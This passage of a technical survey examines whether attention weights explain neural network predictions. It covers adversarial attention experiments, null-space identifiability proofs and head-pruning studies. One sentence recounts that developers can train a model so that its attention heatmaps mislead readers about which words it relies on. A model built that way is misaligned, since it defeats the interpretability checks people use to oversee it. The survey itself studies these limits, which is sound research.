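The weights must sum to one, and the contributions must sum to the score. With $T$ tokens, these two equations leave $T-2$ independent directions in which the weights can move, provided that the tokens don't all contribute equally and no weight drops below zero. Here there are two. One moves weight from "gripping" to "superb", and the other takes, say, 0.02 from "film" and gives 0.01 each to "superb" and "slow". An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, so it has 177 free directions. With $K$ classes, the weights must preserve $K-1$ independent score differences, which leaves $T-K$ directions.

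In a long text, the weights can usually move far without changing the prediction, though the existence of free directions doesn't show this by itself. If one word contributes more than the score per unit of weight and another contributes less, some split of the attention between them gives exactly the original score. If 100 of the 179 words are above the score and 79 are below it, there are 7,900 such two-word heatmaps. When the network is confident, the search can also change the score. For example, if the original probability is 0.998, any score above about 4.4 keeps the probability within 0.01 of it. Finding a distant alternative for one long review therefore follows almost entirely from arithmetic, and is weak evidence about how attention works.

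The same arithmetic shows why the diabetes exception is informative. Suppose "insulin" contributes 6 per unit of weight, every other word contributes 0, and the score is 4.2. Then any weights that preserve the score must put exactly 0.7 on "insulin". Only the remaining 0.3 can move, which limits the divergence to about 0.21. When the search fails to find very different weights for a text, the output does require attention to particular words.

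Shuffling is a better test, because random changes aren't guaranteed to preserve the output. In the four-word review, half the shuffles leave the score at 1.4, but the others lower it to 0.2 or −1.0. If shuffling rarely changes a real network's output, the network must have similar evidence at many positions. The similarity that Mohankumar and colleagues measured among LSTM vectors would have this effect.

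An experiment in *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) supports this. On SST, shuffling lowered an ordinary network's F1, a measure of classification performance that combines precision and recall, by 5.0 points. When an extra training objective tied each encoded vector to the word at its position, shuffling lowered F1 by 18.0 points, while F1 without shuffling fell only from 84.2 to 83.5. So how much shuffling harms performance depends partly on how the encoder is trained.

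The free directions come from the length of the text and not from surplus parameters, so these experiments are not evidence about overparameterisation.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that the alternative weights exist but deny that they are equally good explanations. Their first objection is that attention weights are computed from the encoded vectors by a component that was trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace disconnected this component and chose new weights for each text separately. They did not show that any single network would produce all those alternatives, and they acknowledge that the trained component might be unlikely to produce the adversarial weights.

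The other objection is that attention provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation", so a second explanation does not refute the first. Wiegreffe and Pinter also point out that a second one is easy to find when a network reduces 179 numbers to a single output.

They add that Jain and Wallace had no baseline for how much attention weights vary between ordinary training runs. They then ran four tests, using the same kind of LSTM network and six of the two-way classification data sets.

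### Uniform weights and random seeds

For the first test, Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the networks with every attention weight fixed at $1/T$. This lowered F1 from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB. The drop was larger for diabetes (from 0.775 to 0.706) but below 0.01 for SST and both news data sets. They excluded the news data sets from the later tests because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", but kept SST as a borderline case.

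This is a sensible check on whether a task needs attention, but a network may rely on attention even when the task doesn't require it. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) tested the two separately in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*. On IMDB, a network that used uniform weights from the start of training lost 0.8 percentage points of accuracy, while imposing uniform weights on a network already trained with attention lowered accuracy by 6.3 points. On Yelp reviews the losses were 0.5 and 6.3 points. Apparently the rest of the network can learn to do without attention, but a network trained with attention comes to rely on it.

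For the second test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight networks that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters. The attention weights were surprisingly stable across seeds on SST but varied widely on summaries without diabetes. Jain and Wallace's highly divergent weights for those summaries therefore look less remarkable.

That comparison does little to support attention as a measure of feature importance. If retraining alone gives a different heatmap for the same prediction, the original heatmap partly reflects random initialisation. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say on a conference poster that attention might be bad for explanation if trained models can vary in their weights while giving similar predictions.

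### A whole network trained to disagree

Wiegreffe and Pinter's most direct answer to Jain and Wallace was to train a complete adversarial network. It has to imitate the original network's predictions on all texts while computing different attention weights for them. For each text, training minimises

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b),$$

where $a$ is the adversary, $b$ is the original network, KL is another measure of the difference between two sets of weights, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly training pushes them apart.

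On IMDB, one adversary reached an average divergence of 0.405 with an F1 of 0.906, slightly above the original network's 0.902. Its predicted probabilities differed from the original's by 0.014 on average, compared with 0.011 for an imitator with no incentive to change the weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter reported this adversary because it had the best F1 among those with a divergence above 0.4. Another adversary in their full results, trained with a larger $\lambda$, is stronger evidence against attention because its divergence rose to 0.615 while its F1 was still 0.905. F1 fell to 0.888 only when the divergence reached 0.691, near its maximum.

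On Diabetes, the attention weights were harder to change without affecting the predictions. At a divergence of 0.409, F1 was 0.775, matching the original network's score, but at 0.646 it fell to 0.690. For the positive cases in particular, even modest changes in the weights came with large changes in the predictions. This agrees with Jain and Wallace's exception, and it is stronger evidence because here the whole network could change.

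Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention is easy to manipulate on most of these data sets, but that Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search makes this look considerably easier than it is. In their example, "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", Jain and Wallace's method moves all the attention to one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary gives several words weights above 0.1.

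Overparameterisation could matter in this test, unlike in the text-by-text search, because the adversary and the original are different parameter settings that fit the same data about equally well. The LSTM encoder alone, with 300 numbers per word vector and 128 hidden units in each direction, has about 440,000 parameters, compared with 25,000 training reviews. Surplus parameters may well explain why the adversary can make similar predictions with different attention weights, but Wiegreffe and Pinter did not vary the size of the network, so their results can't confirm this.

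### Reusing the weights in a word-level model

In the remaining test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the trained weights pick out useful words. They built a simpler model that processes each word separately and, in both training and testing, forced it to average the words using weights from elsewhere. The table gives the model's F1 score for four sources of weights.

| Data set | Uniform | Learned by the word-level model | From the LSTM | From the adversary |
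|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The word-level model performed better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself on every data set, though only narrowly on SST. On SST and IMDB, it performed worse with the adversary's weights than with uniform ones. Anemia is an outlier, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute to its skewed classes and to an adversary that diverged less from the original. The adversaries used in this test were more extreme than the best-performing ones. On IMDB, for example, the test used the adversary with a divergence of 0.615 rather than 0.405.

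The result is good evidence that trained attention weights are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they are faithful, because it measures how useful the weights are to a second model rather than what the first model depended on. The weights may also pass some of the LSTM's conclusion on to the word-level model, because the LSTM computes them after reading the whole text.

Wen and colleagues later trained the same kind of adversary and reached a divergence of 0.482 on IMDB at an accuracy of 0.90. They then repeated their earlier comparison of attention with the information in the encoded vectors. The correlation fell by only 0.02 to 0.09 across seven data sets, so the adversary still tended to give informative vectors more weight. This can be reconciled with the word-level test if the adversary's encoder moves evidence to the positions that receive attention. The weights would then correctly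 mark which encoded vectors hold the evidence, but a heatmap of them over the words would be misleading.

### Tasks that compare two texts

Most of these results come from classifying single texts. Vashishth and colleagues repeated the shuffling test on other tasks and found much larger effects. The table shows the results for recurrent networks.

| Task | Normal accuracy (%) | Loss from shuffling (points) |
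|---|---|---|
| SST, sentiment | 83.4 | 1.7 |
| IMDB, sentiment | 90.7 | 5.1 |
| AG News, topic | 96.4 | 0.9 |
| SNLI, inference between sentences | 75.7 | 41.0 |
| CNN, questions about news | 63.4 | 54.8 |
| bAbI, questions needing one fact | 96.1 | 67.8 |

The loss on SNLI leaves the network's accuracy at about 35 per cent, close to guessing among three classes. Shuffling removed nearly all of the quality in translation. It also had a substantial effect on sentiment classification in BERT, an early Transformer, so the small losses on single texts are specific to pooling layers over recurrent encoders and do not extend to classification in general.

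Vashishth and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that attention over a single text is only a gate, which lets some words through more than others, whereas attention in the other tasks also depends on a second text or on the words translated so far. They conclude that weights in the single-text case do not reflect the reasoning behind the prediction. That doesn't quite follow, since a gate could still show which words the network relied on. Redundancy is a simpler explanation, because a review usually repeats its verdict, while often only one sentence in a bAbI story answers the question.

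Even where shuffling the weights causes large losses, a carefully chosen change can preserve the prediction, as the counting argument implies. Jain and Wallace's search found alternative weights for SNLI, CNN and bAbI too, and those in the appendix examples changed the output by 0.005 or less. But Wen and colleagues could not get the jointly trained adversary to produce different weights for inference or question answering. On those tasks, alternative weights exist for individual texts, but none of these studies has shown a network that would compute them itself.

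### Does an explanation have to be unique?

The disagreement about uniqueness is partly about how to interpret a heatmap. In the four-word review, "gripping" had a weight of 0.7, and the alternative weights gave the same score without it. Deleting "gripping" and sharing its attention among the other three words lowers the score from 1.4 to 0, while deleting "superb" lowers it by only 0.07. By leave-one-out, "gripping" is therefore much more important than "superb", even though the network could have reached the same score by attending to "superb". So the existence of alternative weights doesn't show that the highlighted words were unimportant.

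It does rule out a stronger reading, that the network made its prediction because it attended to these words rather than others. Jain and Wallace are right that the output alone can't support this reading. They also think that if several explanations are plausible, the model should highlight all of them, though they allow that others may be satisfied with one that is sufficient. Naim and Asher's *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) notes that having more evidence than necessary may be harmless in classification, because several passages of a review may each be enough to make it favourable. Any one of those passages can explain a favourable prediction, but a reader who wants to know what would have to change to make the prediction unfavourable needs them all.

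Other kinds of explanation have the same problem. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that many incompatible accounts of a small trained network's computation can pass even strict causal tests. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) states the general principle that observations consistent with incompatible explanations cannot establish which one is true. Unlike a hidden mechanism, the attention weights a network used can be read off by anyone with access to it, but it remains uncertain how much the output depended on them.

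Jacovi and Goldberg point out that the trained adversary counts against attention only under a further assumption, that two models that make the same predictions must also reason in the same way. This is doubtful, because two classifiers could always make the same predictions even if one counts words of praise and the other detects a star rating in the text. Their heatmaps should then differ. The adversary therefore proves that predictions don't determine attention weights, but it can't prove that the original network's weights misdescribe that network's reasoning.

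Some critics reject the whole approach of testing attention by changing it. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) reports an argument by Grimsley and colleagues that causal explanation requires changing one thing while keeping everything else the same, which they consider impossible for attention. This seems too strict for a single pooling layer, since Jain and Wallace did keep the encoded vectors fixed. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) made a similar change in a newer vision-language model. It changed only how the model distributed its attention over an image while answering, and kept the total attention to the image constant. This changed the answers, but even "oracle" attention recovered only 49 to 60 per cent of the examples that the model had gained from extra reasoning steps, so attention explained only part of the gain.

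Both papers therefore established something narrower than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace showed that the same prediction can come with many different heatmaps, which is a good reason not to treat any one heatmap as the prediction's unique cause. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that trained weights contain useful information about words, and that even a jointly trained adversary struggled to change the attention on positive diabetes cases while keeping the predictions the same. They also confirmed, with better evidence, that different weights can give the same prediction, and they caution anyone who looks to attention for "one true, faithful interpretation". Bastings and Filippova recount that developers can even train a model so that its attention misleads readers about which words it relies on.

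In practice, whether an attention heatmap passes a test of its own matters more than whether a different heatmap could give the same prediction. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), a study of predicting which laws apply to a legal case, cites Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument that an explanation need not be exclusive. It also removes the sentences with the most attention and checks whether the predicted statutes change.

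## 2019 to 2024: When a head's output does not determine its attention weights

The 2019 experiments kept a network's prediction nearly fixed and let the attention weights change. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) set a stricter condition, asking whether a single head's weights can change without changing the head's output vector at all. If they can, every later step of the network computes exactly what it did before, whatever the task. Brunner and colleagues call the weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely.

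### The proof, step by step

Take a text of $T$ tokens and stack the value vectors as the rows of a matrix $V$. It has $T$ rows and $d_v$ columns, where $d_v$ is the head dimension, the length of each value vector. The weights for one query form a row $a$ of $T$ numbers, and the head outputs $aV$. (Brunner and colleagues also include the matrix that follows the head, which does not affect the argument.)

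1. The rank of $V$, meaning the number of linearly independent rows, is at most the smaller of $T$ and $d_v$.
2. If $T$ is larger than $d_v$, some rows are therefore combinations of others, and there are non-zero vectors $x$ with $xV = 0$. These vectors make up the null space, which has at least $T - d_v$ dimensions. Adding any of them to the weights leaves the output unchanged, because $(a + x)V = aV$.
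3. The new weights must still sum to one, so the entries of $x$ must sum to zero. This extra equation leaves at least $T - d_v - 1$ dimensions.
4. The new weights must not be negative. Softmax never produces an exact zero, so every weight has some room to fall, and a small enough multiple of $x$ keeps them all positive.

So whenever a text has more than $d_v + 1$ tokens, infinitely many valid sets of weights give the same output.

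Suppose there are three tokens whose value vectors are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3. The weights (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) output 2, and so do (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), since $0.2 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 2$. Here $T = 3$ and $d_v = 1$, so the null space has two dimensions. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 leaves one, the direction (1, −2, 1). Moving along it from the equal weights, we can reach (0, 1, 0) at one end, where the middle token has all the attention, and (1/2, 0, 1/2) at the other, where it has none.

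The number of free directions doesn't determine how far the weights can move. From (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) the same direction is available, but the first token's weight can only vary between 0.97 and 0.985 before another weight turns negative. Brunner and colleagues point out that attention concentrated almost entirely on one token can limit the alternatives in this way. The exception is a token whose value is an average of the others, such as the 2 in this example, because its weight can shift to those others without changing the output. Among random vectors of 64 numbers, such tokens are uncommon unless there are far more than a few hundred tokens, so a head may have hundreds of free directions while the weight on its most heavily weighted token is almost fixed.

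### Null spaces in BERT and in current models

The base version of BERT has heads of dimension 64. For a text of 128 tokens, each head's null space has at least 64 dimensions, or 63 if the weights must sum to one. For 512 tokens, these minimums are 448 and 447. With 64 or fewer tokens, there is no null space if the value vectors are linearly independent.

Current models process much longer texts, but many have wider heads and some average over only a small selection of positions. Raschka, in *LLM Architecture Gallery*, lists Domyn Edge, an open-weight model from October 2026 with 3.93 billion parameters. Its developer recommends texts of up to 262,144 tokens. The global layers average over the whole text with heads of dimension 256, while the local layers average over the last 1,024 tokens with heads of dimension 64. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that accepts a million tokens.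 Its heads have dimension 512, and in most layers each query averages over only 512 selected stored entries and a sliding window of the 128 most recent tokens.

| Model and layer | Positions averaged | Head dimension | Free directions, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 128 tokens | 128 | 64 | 63 |
| BERT, 512 tokens | 512 | 64 | 447 |
| Domyn Edge, local layer | 1,024 | 64 | 959 |
| Domyn Edge, global layer | 262,144 | 256 | 261,887 |
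| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, most layers | 640 | 512 | 127 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, first two layers | 128 | 512 | 0 |

The last column requires the weights to sum to one. Context length alone would suggest about a million free directions for the DeepSeek model, but the selection step reduces them to 127. (In 18 of its 40 layers, each selected entry condenses two tokens, so a weight there does not belong to a single token anyway.)

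Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, argues that a similar problem arises when a layer adds the transformed outputs of its heads, because nobody can recover the separate contributions from the sum. The paper puts the ambiguity at 704 numbers per token in each BERT layer. This claim seems too strong for someone who has the trained parameters. BERT's output matrix is 768 by 768, and if it is invertible, its inverse recovers all twelve head outputs. The null space problem, by contrast, remains even for someone who knows both the head's output and every value vector.

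### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the attention weights that does not affect the head's output. They split each row of weights into a component inside the null space of $V$, which contributes zero to the output, and a component perpendicular to it, which they call effective attention.

In the three-token example, the null space consists of all vectors perpendicular to (1, 2, 3). Effective attention is therefore the projection of the weights onto (1, 2, 3):

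$$\frac{a\cdot(1,2,3)}{1^2+2^2+3^2}\,(1,2,3)=\frac{2}{14}\,(1,2,3)=\left(\tfrac17,\tfrac27,\tfrac37\right).$$

With values 1, 2 and 3, the weights (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) both give an output of 2, so they have the same effective attention, (1/7, 2/7, 3/7). These effective weights also give $1/7 + 4/7 + 9/7 = 2$, but they sum to 6/7 instead of 1. In other cases, effective weights can be negative.

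Brunner and colleagues compared raw and effective attention in BERT on Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. The two were identical for passages shorter than 64 tokens, and their correlation fell as the passages grew longer. In the middle layers, raw attention peaked on the separator token that marks the end of each segment. This peak disappeared in effective attention, as did sharp peaks on punctuation between layers 10 and 12. In one passage about the children of military families, removing the null-space component revealed a link between "make" and a "them" 48 positions away, though Brunner and colleagues warned against reading much into a single passage.

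Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, repeated the comparison on five language-understanding tasks. They fine-tuned BERT on each task with ordinary attention, then computed effective attention from a singular value decomposition of each head's value matrix. An image classifier sorted the resulting grids by shape. Under effective attention, vertical stripes, which mostly come from many words attending to a special token, fell from 31.8 to 13.0 per cent of the grids on MRPC, a data set of possible paraphrases. Blocks, which suggest attention within one sentence, rose from 3.4 to 25.5 per cent. The separator token became less prominent on four of the five tasks. The token at the start of the input, which BERT uses for classification, stayed prominent, unlike in the single passage that Brunner and colleagues had examined.

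But Brunner and colleagues report that MRPC pairs average only 58 tokens in the development set, and at that length a head of dimension 64 should have no null space among the real tokens. The change in the patterns may therefore come partly from padding, the blank tokens that fill short inputs up to a set length. Sun and Marasović state their condition in terms of the maximum input length, which was 128. If they included the padding, effective attention could move weight onto positions that the model had masked out.

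A more basic objection is that effective attention depends only on the head's output and the value vectors, so it does not show which tokens the head attended to. The weights (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) also give an output of 2, so their effective attention is again (1/7, 2/7, 3/7). The third token ranks highest, although it received one per cent of the attention. A token with a value vector of zero always gets an effective weight of zero, so the separator's peak may have vanished only because its value vector is small, as with the attention sinks discussed later.

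The null-space component also starts to matter as soon as an input changes. Suppose the second token's value rises from 2 to 2.3 while the weights stay fixed:

| Weights | Old output | New output | Effective attention before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 2 | 2.10 | (1/7, 2/7, 3/7) |
| (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | 2 | 2.18 | (1/7, 2/7, 3/7) |
| (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) | 2 | 2.294 | (1/7, 2/7, 3/7) |

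Each increase is exactly 0.3 times the second raw weight. Effective attention is the same in all three rows, so it cannot predict the different increases. The projection therefore discards information that is useful for measuring feature importance. The proof is correct, but it is a weaker objection to attention as a measure of importance than it first appears. It shows that the weights cannot be determined from the output, but leaves open whether they can be used to predict how the output would change.

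### A projection that still sums to one

Naim and Asher instead object that effective attention weights are hard to interpret because they may be negative and need not sum to one. Their alternative, efficient attention, removes only the part of the null space that satisfies the sum requirement in step 3. Brunner and colleagues had considered this version but decided against it, because the full null space separates the components that affect the output from those that don't.

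In the example, efficient attention removes the direction (1, −2, 1). This turns (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) into (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and leaves the equal weights unchanged. Both sets again have the same projection, and this time it sums to one, as Naim and Asher correctly prove for the general case.

They also claim to prove that efficient weights are never negative, which would make them a probability distribution. The proof, by induction on the number of tokens, fails because it drops the last weight to get a shorter list but still needs the remaining weights to sum to one, which they no longer do. The three-token example is a counterexample to the claim. The efficient attention of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) is about (0.818, 0.333, −0.152), which sums to one and gives the same output of 1.03 but has a negative entry.

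Naim and Asher ran three experiments on four data sets, using the pooling networks from Wiegreffe and Pinter's study instead of Transformers. In the first, they replaced the raw weights with efficient ones. The predictions changed by a root-mean-square difference of 0.02 to 0.03, which they attribute to approximation errors, since in theory the predictions should not change.

Naim and Asher next compared the efficient attention of each original network with that of Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained adversary, and concluded that the two were nearly the same. Their theory doesn't predict this. Two sets of weights are sure to share a projection only if they produce the same averaged vector from the same value vectors, but the adversary has its own encoder and has to match only the final probability. The projection may also have removed little. The encoded vectors in Wiegreffe and Pinter's LSTM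 have 256 numbers and the average IMDB review has 179 tokens, so for most reviews efficient attention should equal raw attention. The distances in Naim and Asher's appendix also cast doubt on their conclusion. By the same weighted measure, the efficient weights of the two networks differ about four to seventeen times as much as their predictions do.

In the last experiment, they replaced every weight $\alpha_i$ with $1 - \alpha_i$ before projecting, and the predictions changed noticeably. They take this as evidence that efficient attention has a causal role. But the new weights for a 179-token review sum to 178, so the vector passed to the output step would be far larger than any in training. A change in the prediction is therefore hardly surprising, and is weak evidence about which tokens mattered.

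### How the keys limit the weights

The proof lets attention weights be chosen freely, but a head has to compute them from queries and keys. In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021), Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues argue that this rules out many of the alternative weights that would give the same output. A text of $T$ tokens has a $T$-by-$T$ grid of scores, each the dot product of a query and a key of length $d_k$, so the rank of the grid is at most $d_k$. A head can produce an alternative grid of weights only if applying softmax to some score grid of rank at most $d_k$ gives those weights.

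Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this by training a one-layer Transformer with keys of length 64 on IMDB and sampling reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. For each review, they built 1,000 random alternatives that satisfied every condition in the proof. Every alternative required a score grid of full rank, but keys of length 64 limit the rank to 64, so the head could not have produced any of them. They postulate, but do not prove, that the weights become more identifiable as the keys get shorter.

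However, random alternatives will nearly always have full rank, so this test would miss the alternatives that a head could produce. Counting equations suggests that such alternatives exist. For 128 tokens and keys of length 64, the grids of weights that a head can produce have $64 \times (128 + 127 - 64) = 12{,}224$ free numbers. Keeping all the head's outputs fixed imposes $128 \times 64 = 8{,}192$ equations. A typical grid therefore has at least 4,032 free directions left, which is half of the $128 \times 63 = 8{,}064$ it would have if we ignored the keys.

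If the keys are at most half as long as the value vectors, the equations outnumber the unknowns at every text length, so there would normally be no alternatives close to the original weights. This argument supports the postulate better than the sampling test does.

On all ten of their text classification data sets, Bhardwaj and colleagues got higher accuracy with keys of length 1 than with keys of length 64, for example 0.884 against 0.803 on IMDB. They suspect that harder tasks need longer keys, and later evidence tentatively supports this. Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, trained language models with about 0.6 billion parameters and tested how well they find information in texts of up to 262,144 tokens. Models with keys of length 512 and value vectors of length 128 scored 37.8 out of 100 on average, while models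 with keys of length 128 and value vectors of length 512 scored 31.3. Scores varied by about three or four points between training runs, so the gap is only suggestive. Still, shortening the keys to make attention identifiable might well weaken a model's retrieval.

### Wider heads have more parameters and smaller null spaces

The bound $T - d_v$ does not involve the number of parameters, and adding parameters can shrink the null space. Doubling the width of BERT's heads to 128, with the same number of heads, would add about 28 million parameters. The minimum dimension of the null space would fall from 448 to 384 at 512 tokens, and from 64 to zero at 128 tokens.

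Bhardwaj and colleagues showed this effect by lengthening the value vectors in an eight-head encoder from 64 to 512 and adding the heads' outputs instead of concatenating them, which required about 1.8 million extra parameters. In the ordinary version trained on IMDB, a null space appeared as soon as a text exceeded 64 tokens. In the wider version, none appeared up to about 380 tokens, so the weights stayed identifiable to that length. They attribute the shortfall from the theoretical 512 to the similarity between the vectors of related words. With keys of length 64, the wider version was also more accurate on IMDB (0.877 against 0.803).

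Head width can also change while the parameter count stays the same. Tokui and colleagues compared models with sixteen heads of dimension 128, eight of 256 and four of 512 in each full-attention layer. On a 600-token text, the null space of one head would have at least 472, 344 and 88 dimensions. Average retrieval scores rose with head width, from 31.3 to 35.5 to 41.2, but the smaller null space is probably not the reason. At the longest lengths tested, the null space has almost as many dimensions as the text has tokens in all three models, and lengthening only the value vectors from 128 to 512 did not improve retrieval.

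Heads do have surplus parameters. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) points out that when a head multiplies two $D \times E$ matrices together, $D^2$ of their $2DE$ parameters are redundant. For example, rotating the queries and keys in the same way changes the parameters but none of the scores. For one BERT head, 4,096 of the 98,304 query and key parameters are redundant, or about 4 per cent. Doubling the head's width would raise the share to about 8 per cent but shrink the null space. Because this redundancy does not affect the scores, it does not affect the attention weights either, and so it produces no alternative heatmaps.

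The number of parameters does matter to whether one network could compute alternative weights for many texts at once. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' ordinary encoder, a head with keys of length 64 has 65,536 query and key parameters, or 61,440 after subtracting the redundant ones. Keeping the head's outputs fixed on a single 128-token text takes 8,192 equations, so eight such texts impose more equations than there are parameters to adjust. The null space permits alternatives for each text separately, but one set of query and key matrices generally couldn't produce them for a whole training set. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary was far less constrained, because every parameter in the network could change and only the predictions had to stay similar.

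## 2019 to 2023: Surplus heads and many equally good attention patterns

Even if a head's output did determine its attention weights, the network might not need that head. Two groups tested this in 2019 by removing heads from trained Transformers. Another training run might also produce a network that attends to different tokens and predicts just as well. The most thorough study of this second possibility came in 2023 and used a task simple enough that researchers could prove which attention patterns can solve it.

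### Removing heads from trained networks

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, multiplied each head's output by a switch $\xi_h$, set to 1 to keep the head and 0 to remove it. They tested an English-to-French translation network with 16 heads per attention layer, and a 144-head BERT model that decides whether one sentence follows from another. They did not retrain either network after removing heads.

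Switching off a single head rarely had much effect on translation quality. Of the 96 self-attention heads that process the English sentence, only 8 changed the BLEU score significantly when switched off, and half of those changes were improvements. Most layers also worked well with only their best head. The clearest exception was the last layer of attention from the French words to the English ones, where keeping only one head lowered the BLEU score by 13.6 points from 36.

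To remove many heads at once, Michel and colleagues ranked them by

$$I_h=\mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|,$$

which is how fast the loss $\mathcal{L}$ changes as the switch is turned, averaged over texts. The absolute value prevents texts where the head helps from cancelling texts where it hurts. Removing the lowest-ranked heads first, they could drop 20 per cent of the heads in the translation network and 40 per cent in BERT without a noticeable loss. Beyond that, performance fell sharply.

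This redundancy develops during training. When heads were removed from a smaller translation network after the first two passes through the data, its performance fell in proportion to the number removed. From the tenth pass on, the network kept 85 to 90 per cent of its BLEU score with up to 40 per cent of its heads removed.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed heads from a trained translation network while continuing to train it, so that the network could adapt. They attached a trainable gate to each head and added a penalty on the expected number of open gates. Nearly every gate ended up fully open or fully closed. For English to Russian, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU by only 0.15, and on film subtitles removing 44 lowered it by 0.25.

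These shares are much larger than Michel and colleagues' 20 per cent, partly because encoder heads are the easiest to remove and the remaining heads could take over the functions of those removed. As heads were removed, some that had attended to adjacent words also began to track grammatical relations.

Most of the heads that survived longest had recognisable roles, such as attending to the next word or linking a verb to its subject. Voita and colleagues also traced the output back through the network to estimate each head's relevance. Heads that concentrated their attention on one token tended to be more relevant, so the weights were a reasonable guide to which heads mattered. But the most relevant head in the first layer, which attended to rare words, had a low average maximum weight.

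They then trained new networks from scratch with the same number of heads in each layer as the pruned ones. The table gives BLEU scores for English to Russian, this time with heads removed from all parts of the network.

| Heads kept, of 144 | Pruned after training | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| 36 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 |

The full network scored 29.6. The gaps between the two columns are small, and the pruned networks had more training, but the gaps suggest that surplus heads help a network learn even if it can later do without them. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) hypothesises a possible reason, which is that each head searches independently for the right attention pattern, so more heads make success more likely. More heads did improve performance on the paper's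 two synthetic tasks.

### Head redundancy in large language models

More recent results confirm that language models have surplus heads, but the number found depends on the method used to find them. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied 14 Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers used a simple score to classify heads as inactive on each input, switched those heads off, and measured accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. On average, they could switch off 12 per cent of the heads while keeping accuracy within 1 per cent of the original.

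Attention weights were a poor guide to which heads were inactive. A common rule treats a head as inactive if it attends mostly to the first token. This rule found only 4.6 per cent on average, compared with 12 per cent using the best of eleven other scores for each model. The length of a head's output vector, relative to other heads in its layer, was the best score for 8 of the 14 models. Choosing the best score for each model favours the alternatives somewhat, but the gap is too large to dismiss for the instruction-tuned OLMo model, where the first-token rule found 1.5 per cent and output length found 19.5 per cent.

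Heads also differ in how redundant they are. *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization* (2025) reports that removing one particular head in the first layer reduced performance to near zero, while removing some others preserved or improved it.

A head may also be surplus for one purpose but necessary for another. Chowdhury (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, switched off 729 heads in GPT-2-XL, about 60 per cent of the total. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, improved by 0.92 on the benchmark used to choose the heads, but the model reproduced 91.5 per cent fewer memorised training passages.

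*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies a simplified model in which the data has $F$ hidden features. It finds that about $H-F$ of a layer's $H$ heads are surplus, leaving roughly one head per feature, though $F$ is unknown for natural language.

### What a removable head's heatmap can show

Suppose a review classifier adds up the outputs of three heads. Heads A and B both attend to "dreadful" and each adds −3 to the score, while head C attends to "the" and adds nothing. The score is −6, which gives a probability of 0.002 that the review is positive. Removing A raises the probability to only 0.05, so the decision stays the same. Removing B has the same effect, and removing C changes nothing. All three heads would therefore count as redundant in a test that removes one head at a time and checks only the decision.

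However, some of their heatmaps are more informative than others. Removing both A and B raises the probability to 0.5, so their attention to "dreadful" reflects what the prediction depends on. C attends to "the", which the prediction doesn't depend on, because its weights must sum to 1 and so have to fall on some token. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* reports the same effect in its model, where heads that don't focus on the relevant token have to focus on irrelevant ones.

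A heatmap from a removable head is therefore weak evidence about the output until someone has checked whether other heads have the same function. Averaging all the heads doesn't solve this. If BERT can lose 40 per cent of its 144 heads on a task, about 58 removable heads still supply 40 per cent of the weight in the averaged heatmap. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes much of the redundancy to heads that concentrate their attention on the start token. The next section covers these attention sinks.

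### A bracket task with a known solution

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) used a task with exact rules to determine whether a head that a network needs must have a particular attention pattern. (This is a different group from Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, who measured mutual information.) Their paper, *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, uses "myopic" to describe methods that examine one component of a network at a time.

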